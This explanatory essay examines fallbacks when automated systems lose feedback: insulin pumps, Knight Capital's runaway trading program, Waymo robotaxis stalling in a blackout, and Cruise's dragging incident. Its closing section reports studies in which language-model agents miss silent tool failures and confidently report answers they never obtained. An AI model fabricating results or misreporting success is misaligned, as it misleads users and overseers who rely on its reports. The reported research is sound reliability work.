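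The limited state protects a wearer with a faulty sensor better than one with a leaking infusion site. It stops the algorithm from acting on bad readings, but if the site leaks, the preset dose doesn't reach the body properly either, and only a person can fix that. In the 13-week trial of 240 people that supported the first FDA decision, the only case of ketoacidosis followed a suspected infusion-site failure.

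### Why other systems keep insulin flowing

Researchers at the University of Cambridge used a similar fallback in their trial systems. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, describe a system in which a smartphone algorithm sends the pump a new rate every ten minutes. If sensor readings stop, the pump returns to its preset rate within 30 minutes, which they say limits the risk of both under- and over-delivery. Musolino, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility*, apply the same rule when the phone is out of range or stops working.

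Patients and their relatives have also built their own systems from published computer code. *Positionspapier*, an Austrian position paper by Kietaibl, Schütz-Fuhrmann and colleagues (2024), explains that these open-source systems return to the stored basal rate after a set time without sensor readings or reliable contact with the pump. They do this to keep insulin flowing and so reduce the risk of ketoacidosis. The systems don't adjust the dose for high or low glucose in this mode, so the paper advises frequent glucose checks.

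The Cambridge systems also respond differently to losing the sensor than to losing the phone. Their pump has its own receiver for the sensor, so it can still get glucose readings when the phone is out of reach. The pump then stops insulin if glucose falls below a set limit. Musolino and colleagues initially set this limit at 3.9 mmol/L and allowed settings from 2.8 to 5.0 mmol/L. If the sensor itself fails, the pump can't apply this rule and delivers insulin at the preset rate.

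The system may also fail to receive confirmation that the pump delivered a dose. It then can't correctly calculate how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, and it could repeat a dose the wearer has already received. Blauw and colleagues recommend that the system query the pump if confirmation doesn't arrive on time. If communication remains unreliable, automation should stop.

### Two severe lows after the link failed

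An earlier Cambridge system had no such rule in the pump. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) combined two home trials with 24 adults and 16 adolescents. Each participant spent three or four weeks with automated insulin delivery at night and an equal period without it. Automation raised the share of the night that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 8.0 mmol/L from 41% to 59% and reduced the time below that range.

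Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose while automation was working, but two adults had one about an hour after the wireless link to the pump failed. In both cases, the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose.

Thabit and colleagues don't report what the pump delivered during that hour. Bally and colleagues, writing about earlier systems in general, say that the pump delivered its preset rate when communication with the algorithm failed. If this pump did the same, the fallback increased delivery from zero to the full basal rate just as glucose was falling, which was less cautious than leaving delivery at zero.

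But the extra insulin probably didn't cause either low. Participants received a median of 6 units over the eight night hours without automation, or about 0.75 units an hour. In the invented patient, an hour at that rate would eventually lower glucose by about 1.9 mmol/L compared with continued suspension. Most of that effect would come after the first hour, so the resumed insulin could more easily have prolonged a low than started one.

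Both adults had a history of hypoglycaemia without the usual warning symptoms, and other causes probably contributed. One had been more physically active that day. The other had probably received too much insulin by mistake while changing an infusion set during the night. Both recovered fully.

A working sensor might not have prevented these lows. In the FDA's type 2 trial, one person took a larger manual bolus than the meal required. The algorithm detected falling glucose and stopped insulin an hour after the bolus, but the person still had a severe low because the bolus was already in the body.

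The study is also too small to give a reliable estimate of how much risk a lost link adds. Participants used automation on 856 nights, and it was interrupted about once every five nights, or roughly 170 times. More than 60% of these interruptions came from problems with the pump's wireless link or from missing sensor readings. Two severe lows among so many interruptions are still a reason for concern.

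They do suggest that a fallback should depend on the last reliable information. If the algorithm had just suspended insulin because it predicted a low, keeping it off for a limited time would be more sensible than immediately returning to the preset rate. Thabit and colleagues mention simpler pumps that stop insulin for up to two hours when glucose reads low, which reduces the number and length of night-time lows. The time limit matters because continued suspension would eventually lead to ketoacidosis.

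### The preset rate has to be right

A preset fallback works well only if its setting is right, and that setting may be months old. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, tested the settings of 12 adults with insulin pumps, using about 45 days of records for each. They removed the hours around the largest glucose peaks, which mostly follow meals, and used the remaining data to measure how much glucose rose or fell in each hour of the day. Glucose should stay level when the basal rate is correct, but 286 of the 288 hourly values showed a change.

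This sounds worse than it is, because the study counts any change as an error and doesn't assess whether the errors matter clinically. Smaller meals may also remain in the data. The size of the changes is more informative. Hourly changes ranged from a fall of 1.6 mmol/L to a rise of 2.6, and added up to an average of 11.1 mmol/L a day, or nearly 0.5 an hour.

For the invented patient, a change of that size would make the basal rate almost a quarter too high or too low. This would do little harm during the two hours a new sensor takes to warm up. But if every error went in the same direction for eight hours, his glucose would move by about 3.7 mmol/L, enough to take him from 7 mmol/L to below the target range.

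Automation can hide a bad preset rate because the algorithm keeps correcting for it, so the error may cause trouble only when the sensor fails. Kietaibl and colleagues suggest comparing the preset rate with what the pump delivers away from meals and exercise. If the algorithm often delivers more, the preset rate is probably too low, and if it constantly delivers less, the rate is probably too high. They also recommend reassessing children's and adolescents' insulin needs every three to four months, because growth and puberty change them. A fallback based on recent delivery, like the one in the Omnipod guide, needs less manual correction, though a few days of illness could skew it.

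### How often automation drops out

Recent systems spend little time in their fallback state. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025) found that, with each of two sensors, users spent a median of 2% of their time in limited mode, or about 29 minutes a day. One sensor, the Dexcom G6, has a two-hour warm-up every ten days, which would account for about 12 of those minutes. Its users also spent a median of 3% of their time in manual mode, compared with 0% for users of the other sensor. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System* (2025) reports that automation was active more than 93% of the time in a trial of a different system.

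Serious harm also appears to be uncommon. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026) followed about 100 people for a year after they started using the Omnipod 5. They had three severe lows, compared with eight in the year before, and six hospital visits for high glucose or ketoacidosis, compared with 15. The study attributed none of the six visits to pump failure. Connectivity problems were rare, though one person stopped using the system because of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pump. Its yearly totals also combine the benefits of automation with any harm from losing it, so low totals don't prove that the fallback is safe.

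The usual glucose statistics can't show what happened during an outage, because they come from the sensor that failed. *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults* (2025) warns that they may not reflect a patient's glucose control when sensor data is missing. If someone's glucose fell to 3 mmol/L during a five-hour outage and recovered before the sensor did, the low would not appear in the statistics.

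A second, independent sensor could record glucose levels during an outage. Musolino and colleagues planned to measure glucose during their trial by having participants wear one for up to 14 days at a time, with the readings hidden from them. Comparing such readings with the pump's record of lost signals would show whether the preset insulin rate kept glucose steady.

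## A trading system that did not stop and robotaxis that did

The designers of an insulin pump expect its sensor to fail and choose a fallback in advance. The stockbroker Knight Capital had no fallback in case its trading program lost count of its own trades. When that happened on 1 August 2012, the program kept trading for 45 minutes. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to wait when uncertain until a person answered a question. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many of them waited that they blocked streets.

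### How Knight's program lost count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to SMARS, a program that sent orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues.

SMARS received a customer's order, called the parent order, and split it into smaller child orders. Each child order was an action, and the outcome signal was the venue's report that it had executed the order. In an old part of SMARS called Power Peg, a function originally added up the executed shares, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

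Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could send orders but no longer had the count it needed to stop.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its new code, meant to replace Power Peg, reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

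When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system registered that the market had filled the parent orders, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

The faulty code processed only 212 parent orders, but SMARS generated so many child orders from them that trading venues executed over 4 million, an average of nearly 19,000 for each parent order. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

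The orders also changed the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid more, or received less, than they otherwise would have.

### Unread warnings and a harmful repair

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, separate orders for early trading triggered automated internal e-mails to staff. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled", and staff had received 97 of them by the 9:30 opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

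Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. The account temporarily held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order, so staff could not quickly work out where the new shares were coming from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and did not display each account's limits. It also ran late when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate during the incident. The firm never completely lost its outcome signal, but the signal reached only staff, who had trouble interpreting it, and not the program sending the orders.

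The technology staff then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so further customer orders started it there, and the problem got worse.

Undoing a software update helps only if the earlier version is safe, though it is a natural response to a failure that comes just after the update. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if nobody had found the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

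A broker that disconnects and stops sending orders leaves its customers' trades unfinished, and it still owns whatever it has already bought by mistake. SMARS could stop adding to the error, but stopping would not reverse the trades it had already made, just as turning off an insulin pump does not remove the insulin it has already delivered.

### Limits that do not need the missing signal

A check outside SMARS could have stopped the orders without the lost count. The simplest kind compares the total number of shares in the orders SMARS sends with the total in the orders it receives. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS sends child orders of 100 shares each. Some child orders may go unfilled, so the program may have good reason to order more than 1,000 shares in total. A generous limit of ten times the customer's order would still stop the program after 100 child orders. This check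 uses only order sizes, so it works even if no venue reports an execution. The SEC gives a comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS as an example of the controls Knight lacked.

An exposure limit caps the value of a firm's positions. It needs reports of executions, but those reports don't have to come through the program being checked. At Knight, they were already reaching the 33 Account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

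A rough estimate of what a working limit might have saved assumes that the two unwanted positions, together worth $6.65 billion, grew steadily for 45 minutes and that the loss was always proportional to their size.

| Exposure limit | Time until it stops the orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | less than 1 second | about $140,000 |
| $100 million | about 41 seconds | about $7 million |
| $1 billion | about 7 minutes | about $69 million |
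| No working limit | 45 minutes | about $460 million |

The times are uncertain because the pace probably rose when staff spread the fault to more servers. The estimated losses under a limit may be too high, since smaller positions would have moved prices less. Even so, a limit fifty times as high as Knight's would have prevented almost all of the loss. The limit did not have to be precise, because the error was thousands of times larger than Knight's limit.

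An exposure limit would fail if execution reports also stopped. A stricter version counts every order as executed as soon as the firm sends it, until a venue confirms it was cancelled. Lost reports then make the limit stop trading sooner. Assuming the worst is practical here because the firm can calculate the worst case. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they ignored outstanding orders.

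The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required controls of this kind. Brokers with direct access to the exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

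Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied with the rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

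An earlier accident had given Knight a chance to find this weakness. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after any execution, a simple limit that works even when the data are wrong. But Knight didn't ask whether other systems needed limits too, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only the exact problem that had just happened.

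### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but a car can request help from a remote worker when its software can't confidently determine how to proceed. The worker advises the car but does not steer it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

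The cars could treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But in some cases a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and stayed where it was until the answer came.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

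Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and erratic driving by other people.

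The city's agencies found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three that directly affected the fire department. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in. Another car blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. A third blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

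Moving the cars was also slow. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but left the stalled cars in the road.

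### Why so many cars stopped together

Self-driving experts quoted by Axios at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and the remote workers. Waymo says there were too many requests. Either way, the car has to do something while nobody answers, and the formal results on asking for help don't specify what. Waymo's rule was to wait, which works well when the answer comes within a few seconds.

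An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can fail suddenly. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote workers who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once the cars still moving send only 40 a minute.

| Each moving car asks once every | Requests a minute if all cars are moving | Cars stopped for an answer | Time each one waits |
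|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 32 | about 16 | about half a minute |
| 16 minutes | 50 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 100 | 480 | 12 minutes |

In the first row, the system seems to work well and has some spare capacity. If the cars request confirmation about three times as often, the number of stopped cars rises thirtyfold. Neither a test with a few cars nor a small outage would reveal this. Waymo says that its confirmation rule dates from its early deployment and worked during smaller outages.

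The table leaves out how the stopped cars affected everyone else. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then help little, because a car with permission to go still cannot move until the one in front does. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than a shortage of workers would on its own. He also thinks the jams may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

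Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view fits Waymo's account. A cautious stop can be reasonable for each car and still block a city if hundreds of cars stop within the same hour. But the rule to wait was part of the cars' software, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate completely.

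### Making the cars more decisive

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send this information to its cars, which Waymo says lets them cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars with this information do not need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, so staff can respond earlier.

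In the invented example, removing nine requests in ten would cut the busiest case from 100 requests a minute to 10, which the workers could answer immediately. Doubling the number of workers would still leave 160 cars waiting. Sending one message to the whole fleet is therefore a sensible solution, as long as the cars can cross safely without confirmation.

If a disaster brought down the mobile network, however, the cars would receive neither the outage notice nor any answers. A car could partly avoid this problem by using its own recent observations, since five dark lights in a row are good evidence of a blackout. The outage notice also makes the cars depend on a shared judgement. If a notice were wrong, or if crossing without confirmation proved dangerous in some common situation, many cars could make the same mistake at once.

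Critics were most worried about larger emergencies. Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for, pointing out that California often loses power. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and a co-author argued that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. San Francisco's agencies made a similar request to the state and asked that the planning requirements grow with the size of a company's fleet.

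Later stoppages had other causes, which strengthens their concern. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. Waiting drains the battery a car needs to leave, so a long wait can turn a temporary stop into a breakdown. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed that day. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

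A notice about dark traffic lights would not have helped in either case. Nor would a general instruction to be bolder, since a car should not drive into deep water. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in late 2026 after its cars had driven through construction zones. Those cars should have stopped or turned away.

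### Official responses in 2026

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA's summary, the company declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had asked Waymo what caused the stoppages, but its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design, and makes no finding on the blackout.

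The state legislature went further with SB 1246, a bill on autonomous vehicles that became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). A version of the bill summarised by CalMatters would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote-assistance sessions that could take place at once. This deals directly with the queue of requests, whatever they are about. The requirement would be expensive if taken literally, because every car might need help at once in a citywide emergency. A company could comply more cheaply by building cars that request help less often.

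Another measure depends less on the cars' own decisions. The California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, an analysis of the bill, describes rules that let local emergency officials order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes of receiving a message. The company then learns where stopped cars do the most harm, which a waiting car may be unable to detect. The measure still works only if the company can communicate with the cars and the streets are clear enough for them to leave.

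### A car that pulled over with a person beneath it

A robotaxi that pulls over to the side of the road would avoid most of the trouble in San Francisco, but pulling over seriously injured a woman there in October 2023. Another car had hit her and thrown her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (about six metres), Fortune (2024) reports.

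The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, confirms the fault in its record of the recall that followed, which covered software on 950 vehicles. Cruise told NHTSA that after some collisions, its collision-detection software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* adds that this could increase the risk of injury.

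The engineering firm Exponent found three errors behind the decision to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. Its sensors had detected the other car hitting her, and the Cruise car had slowed slightly before it hit her too. She then fell out of view of the lidar, which detects objects with laser light, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

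Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor scrape because it takes the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is in the way. After the collision, the car no longer had a reliable signal of whether anyone was. A person's disappearance from the sensors is not evidence that the road is clear, just as a hidden reward is not a reward of zero. The last reliable information showed a pedestrian in front of the car, which was a reason to stay still until someone had checked.

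Waymo's cars and the Cruise car therefore needed opposite fallbacks. A car waiting for an answer in an open lane should usually find somewhere out of the way to wait, while a car that has just hit someone and lost track of them should not move at all. Neither fallback is safe for every loss of information, so the choice has to depend on what the car detected before it lost the signal.

### A limit on actions and a limit on stops

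In Knight's case, the program caused harm by repeating an action without registering its effects. Each extra order added to the position, so a limit on the program's total output would have contained the damage. The limit could have worked without any information about other firms or the rest of the market.

A limit inside each robotaxi would not solve Waymo's problem in the same way, because the harm depends on how many other cars have stopped and where. Suppose each of 800 cars stops independently for 1% of the time. On average, eight are stopped at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If a shared cause instead stops all 800 together for 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but at any moment either none are stopped or all 800 are. A safety report that gave only the average would not distinguish the two cases.

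Someone therefore has to watch the fleet as a whole, for example by counting unanswered requests and the cars stopped in each district. Waymo's new alert does part of this. The company could also decide in advance that once perhaps 20 cars in an area have been waiting for more than two minutes, it will stop sending cars there and start moving those already there. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

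The two kinds of limit can conflict. An exchange or a broker that shuts off every automated trader after the same warning could cause a simultaneous stop like the one in which robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco. If many firms used the same threshold, they might all stop trading at once, and investors who needed to trade would have trouble finding buyers or sellers. The case for disconnecting Knight's program is much simpler because the fault was confined to that one program at one firm.

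### How often stopping prevents harm

Stops that prevent accidents are usually harder to study than accidents and traffic jams, because they leave nothing to investigate. The SEC mentions that one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it gives no figures on how often this happened or how much money it saved. Judging automatic shutdowns only by famous failures could make them look either essential or useless, depending on which failures one reads about.

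The most useful missing number about the blackout is how often remote workers told a car not to cross. Waymo has not published it, or the total number of requests. If workers almost always told the cars to proceed, the confirmations prevented little harm and Waymo was right to remove them. If workers often spotted a pedestrian or a speeding car, removing the confirmations could cause crashes that are worse than the traffic jams.

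Even if none of the 7,000 successful crossings led to a crash and each was an independent trial, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. Some of those cars also crossed with a worker's confirmation, so we can't tell from the total how safely they would have crossed without it.

The size of the harm from stopping is also uncertain. San Francisco's agencies warn that their records are incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency and did not report every blocked bus or fire engine. The agencies also can't easily separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the blackout, which by itself raised emergency calls by about 40%. Comparing Waymo with its competitors doesn't help much. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but Smart Cities Dive notes that those cars had human drivers on board.

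Investigators also depend on what companies tell them. After the 2023 collision, Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune. That account implied that the fallback had worked. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not disclosed that the car had moved again after stopping.

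## Language-model agents that do not see what their actions did

An agent built on a language model usually has no separate sensor for the things it changes, whereas a stalled robotaxi can at least measure that it isn't moving. The agent's only evidence about its actions is the text that other programs or people send back.

When the model calls a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. Error messages and the user's replies arrive in the same way. An agent that writes software also gets results from tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. Any of these signals can be empty, late or false.

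| Signal | Empty | Late | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | A search returns nothing because the service is down | A bank balance dates from before the last payment | A price has the right format but the wrong value |
| Error message | A command fails without printing anything | A server accepts a job that fails an hour later | A payment goes through but the tool reports a timeout |
| Test result | The test program finds no tests to run | The tests finish after the agent has published the code | The tests pass because none of them covers the change |
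| User reply | Nobody answers | The answer comes after the agent has acted | The user types "looks good" without reading |

An agent that sends an email or submits a web form often gets no sign of its effect, because any effect happens later and somewhere else. When a mail server accepts a message, the agent learns only that the server has it. A website may display the same thank-you page whether the form goes to a person or to a spam folder.

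Some failures also look like successes. Web services attach a status code to each reply, and "200 OK" means the request worked. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes services that return this code with a text such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often accept as a correct final answer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the programs that run language models or route requests to them, and found none that rewrites or annotates a failed result before the model sees it. Some agent frameworks add error handling. Google's, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, which is useful if the first request never arrived but risks repeating the action if it did.

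### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Researchers test agents by breaking their tools on purpose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 simulated multi-step tasks, including booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In each trial, the tools failed once and then worked normally. The agent received an explicit error when a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter whose name had changed. In the fourth kind of failure, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

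The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. None was among the strongest available by late 2026. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those where the planned failure never occurred.

| What happened to the tool | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a normal run | Agent called one tool three or more times in a row afterwards | Trial hit the limit of 15 calls |
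|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 23.2% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 24.8% |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Rejected a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 31.7% |
| Returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 25.9% |

The agents responded to more than 90% of explicit errors but missed about 40% of wrong values. They also reported problems in about a quarter of the trials where the call had worked (first row), so some of the 58.8% for wrong values may be luck rather than detection.

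The column on final states is less reassuring than it looks. Two normal runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and of the four failures, only a missing tool clearly lowered that figure. But Kraishan's wrong values changed what the agent received, not the simulated world, so an agent that passes on a wrong fuel level misinforms the user without changing the final state.

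The reasoning versions of the agents were no more careful than the non-reasoning versions. They treated a failure as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered at about the same rate. Most of this difference came from Qwen3, and three pairs of models are too few to generalize from.

Kraishan also added a line to the two Claude versions' instructions, asking the agent to check each result against what it had expected. The agents detected about the same share of wrong values with the line (59.6%) as without it (60.6%). In an earlier study that Kraishan discusses, Sun and colleagues found that a short warning did help models that only had to accept or reject a single output. A general instruction to check may help less when a model also has to keep track of a long plan.

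The test is less informative about whether agents stop or ask for help when they should. The agents had instructions to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and the user's messages were written in advance, so a question could not get a real answer. Detection is also hard to measure from what an agent writes. Kraishan used a language model to judge detection, and its verdict matched a human's in about 86% of the trials both coded.

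### Results that no tool returned

An agent that misses a failure may report a success that never happened. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this silent failure, as opposed to honestly admitting that the data is unavailable. In its tests, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of the runs with a failure, and in 6% to 26% they confidently gave a specific answer that they had never obtained.

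These fabrications began when the agent accepted bad data the first time it received it, rather than after many failed retries, so a limit on retries would not have prevented them. The paper also gives a reason to prefer its scoring method, which is that two language models agreed closely when they compared the final answer with the true one, but only moderately when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories.

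*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates the same two situations in a simpler setting, where the agent must call a tool and answer from its output. In a signalled failure, the tool returns an error such as a timeout, while in an unsignalled failure it reports success but returns nothing usable because the content is, for example, empty, cut short or redacted. Whether the failure was signalled explained almost all of the variation in the results.

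Earlier tests had similar results. *ToolMaze*, which Kraishan also discusses, gave agents alternative routes to their goal and found that they recovered least often from failures without an error message. Explicit errors seem easier to solve. In *PALADIN*, another study in Kraishan's survey, training raised the rate of recovery after execution errors from about 24% to 90%.

The range of tests is still narrow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) broke the tools in four simulated businesses, with five tasks in each, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which were both old models by the end of 2026. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) covers more kinds of failure, including partial, outdated and contradictory results. It tests plausible but wrong outputs separately because they raise no ordinary error. Newer models may well detect more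 of these failures.

If the pattern holds, instructing an agent to act less after losing feedback would often have no effect, because the agent doesn't detect the loss. An insulin pump's software can detect missing readings by counting the minutes since the last one, but when a language-model agent receives a wrong number, no reading is missing, so the number has to be checked against something else. Ordinary software can do some of this checking before the number reaches the model, for example by rejecting a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity.

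### A payment that times out

Even an agent that detects the failure may not know what happened. Suppose an agent has to pay a £200 bill that is due today. It sends the request to the bank, waits 30 seconds and gets a timeout error. The agent would get the same error whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid the bill and only the confirmation got lost.

If a second payment would cost the customer £60, in bank charges and time spent getting the money back, and an unpaid bill would cost a £30 late fee, the best choice depends on the chance that the first payment went through.

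| Chance that the first payment went through | Expected cost of retrying | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £6 | £27 |
| One in three | £20 | £20 |
| 50% | £30 | £15 |
| 90% | £54 | £3 |

Neither "carry on" nor "stop" is a good general rule here. A framework that automatically retried three times could do much worse than the table shows. If every payment went through but every confirmation got lost, the customer would pay £800.

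Most banks can also list recent payments. If the agent checks the list before acting again, it can stop if the payment is there and retry if it isn't, which almost eliminates the risk of paying twice or not at all. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds this check into the software around the model. After an uncertain result, the software checks whether the action has already had its intended effect and allows a retry only if it hasn't. In the paper's tests, this made agents more reliable without any change to the model.

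Checking the list of payments is a form of probing. A controller with an unknown gain has to act on the system it controls to learn anything, but reading the list moves no money. The check takes perhaps a second and the information is worth up to £20 in this example, so there is hardly any trade-off.

However, the list can be out of date. Suppose one time in twenty it doesn't yet include a payment that has gone through. If the agent starts from a 50% chance that the payment went through, and retries whenever it is missing from the list, it pays twice in 2.5% of cases. The expected cost is £1.50, still a tenth of the cost of stopping. Waiting a few minutes and checking again would lower the expected cost further.

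A request key deals with the outdated list too. The agent's software attaches a unique number to the payment, and the bank records the numbers it receives. If a request arrives with a number the bank has already processed, the bank returns the earlier result without paying again. Engineers call such a request idempotent, because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The agent can then retry safely and learn from the reply what happened the first time.

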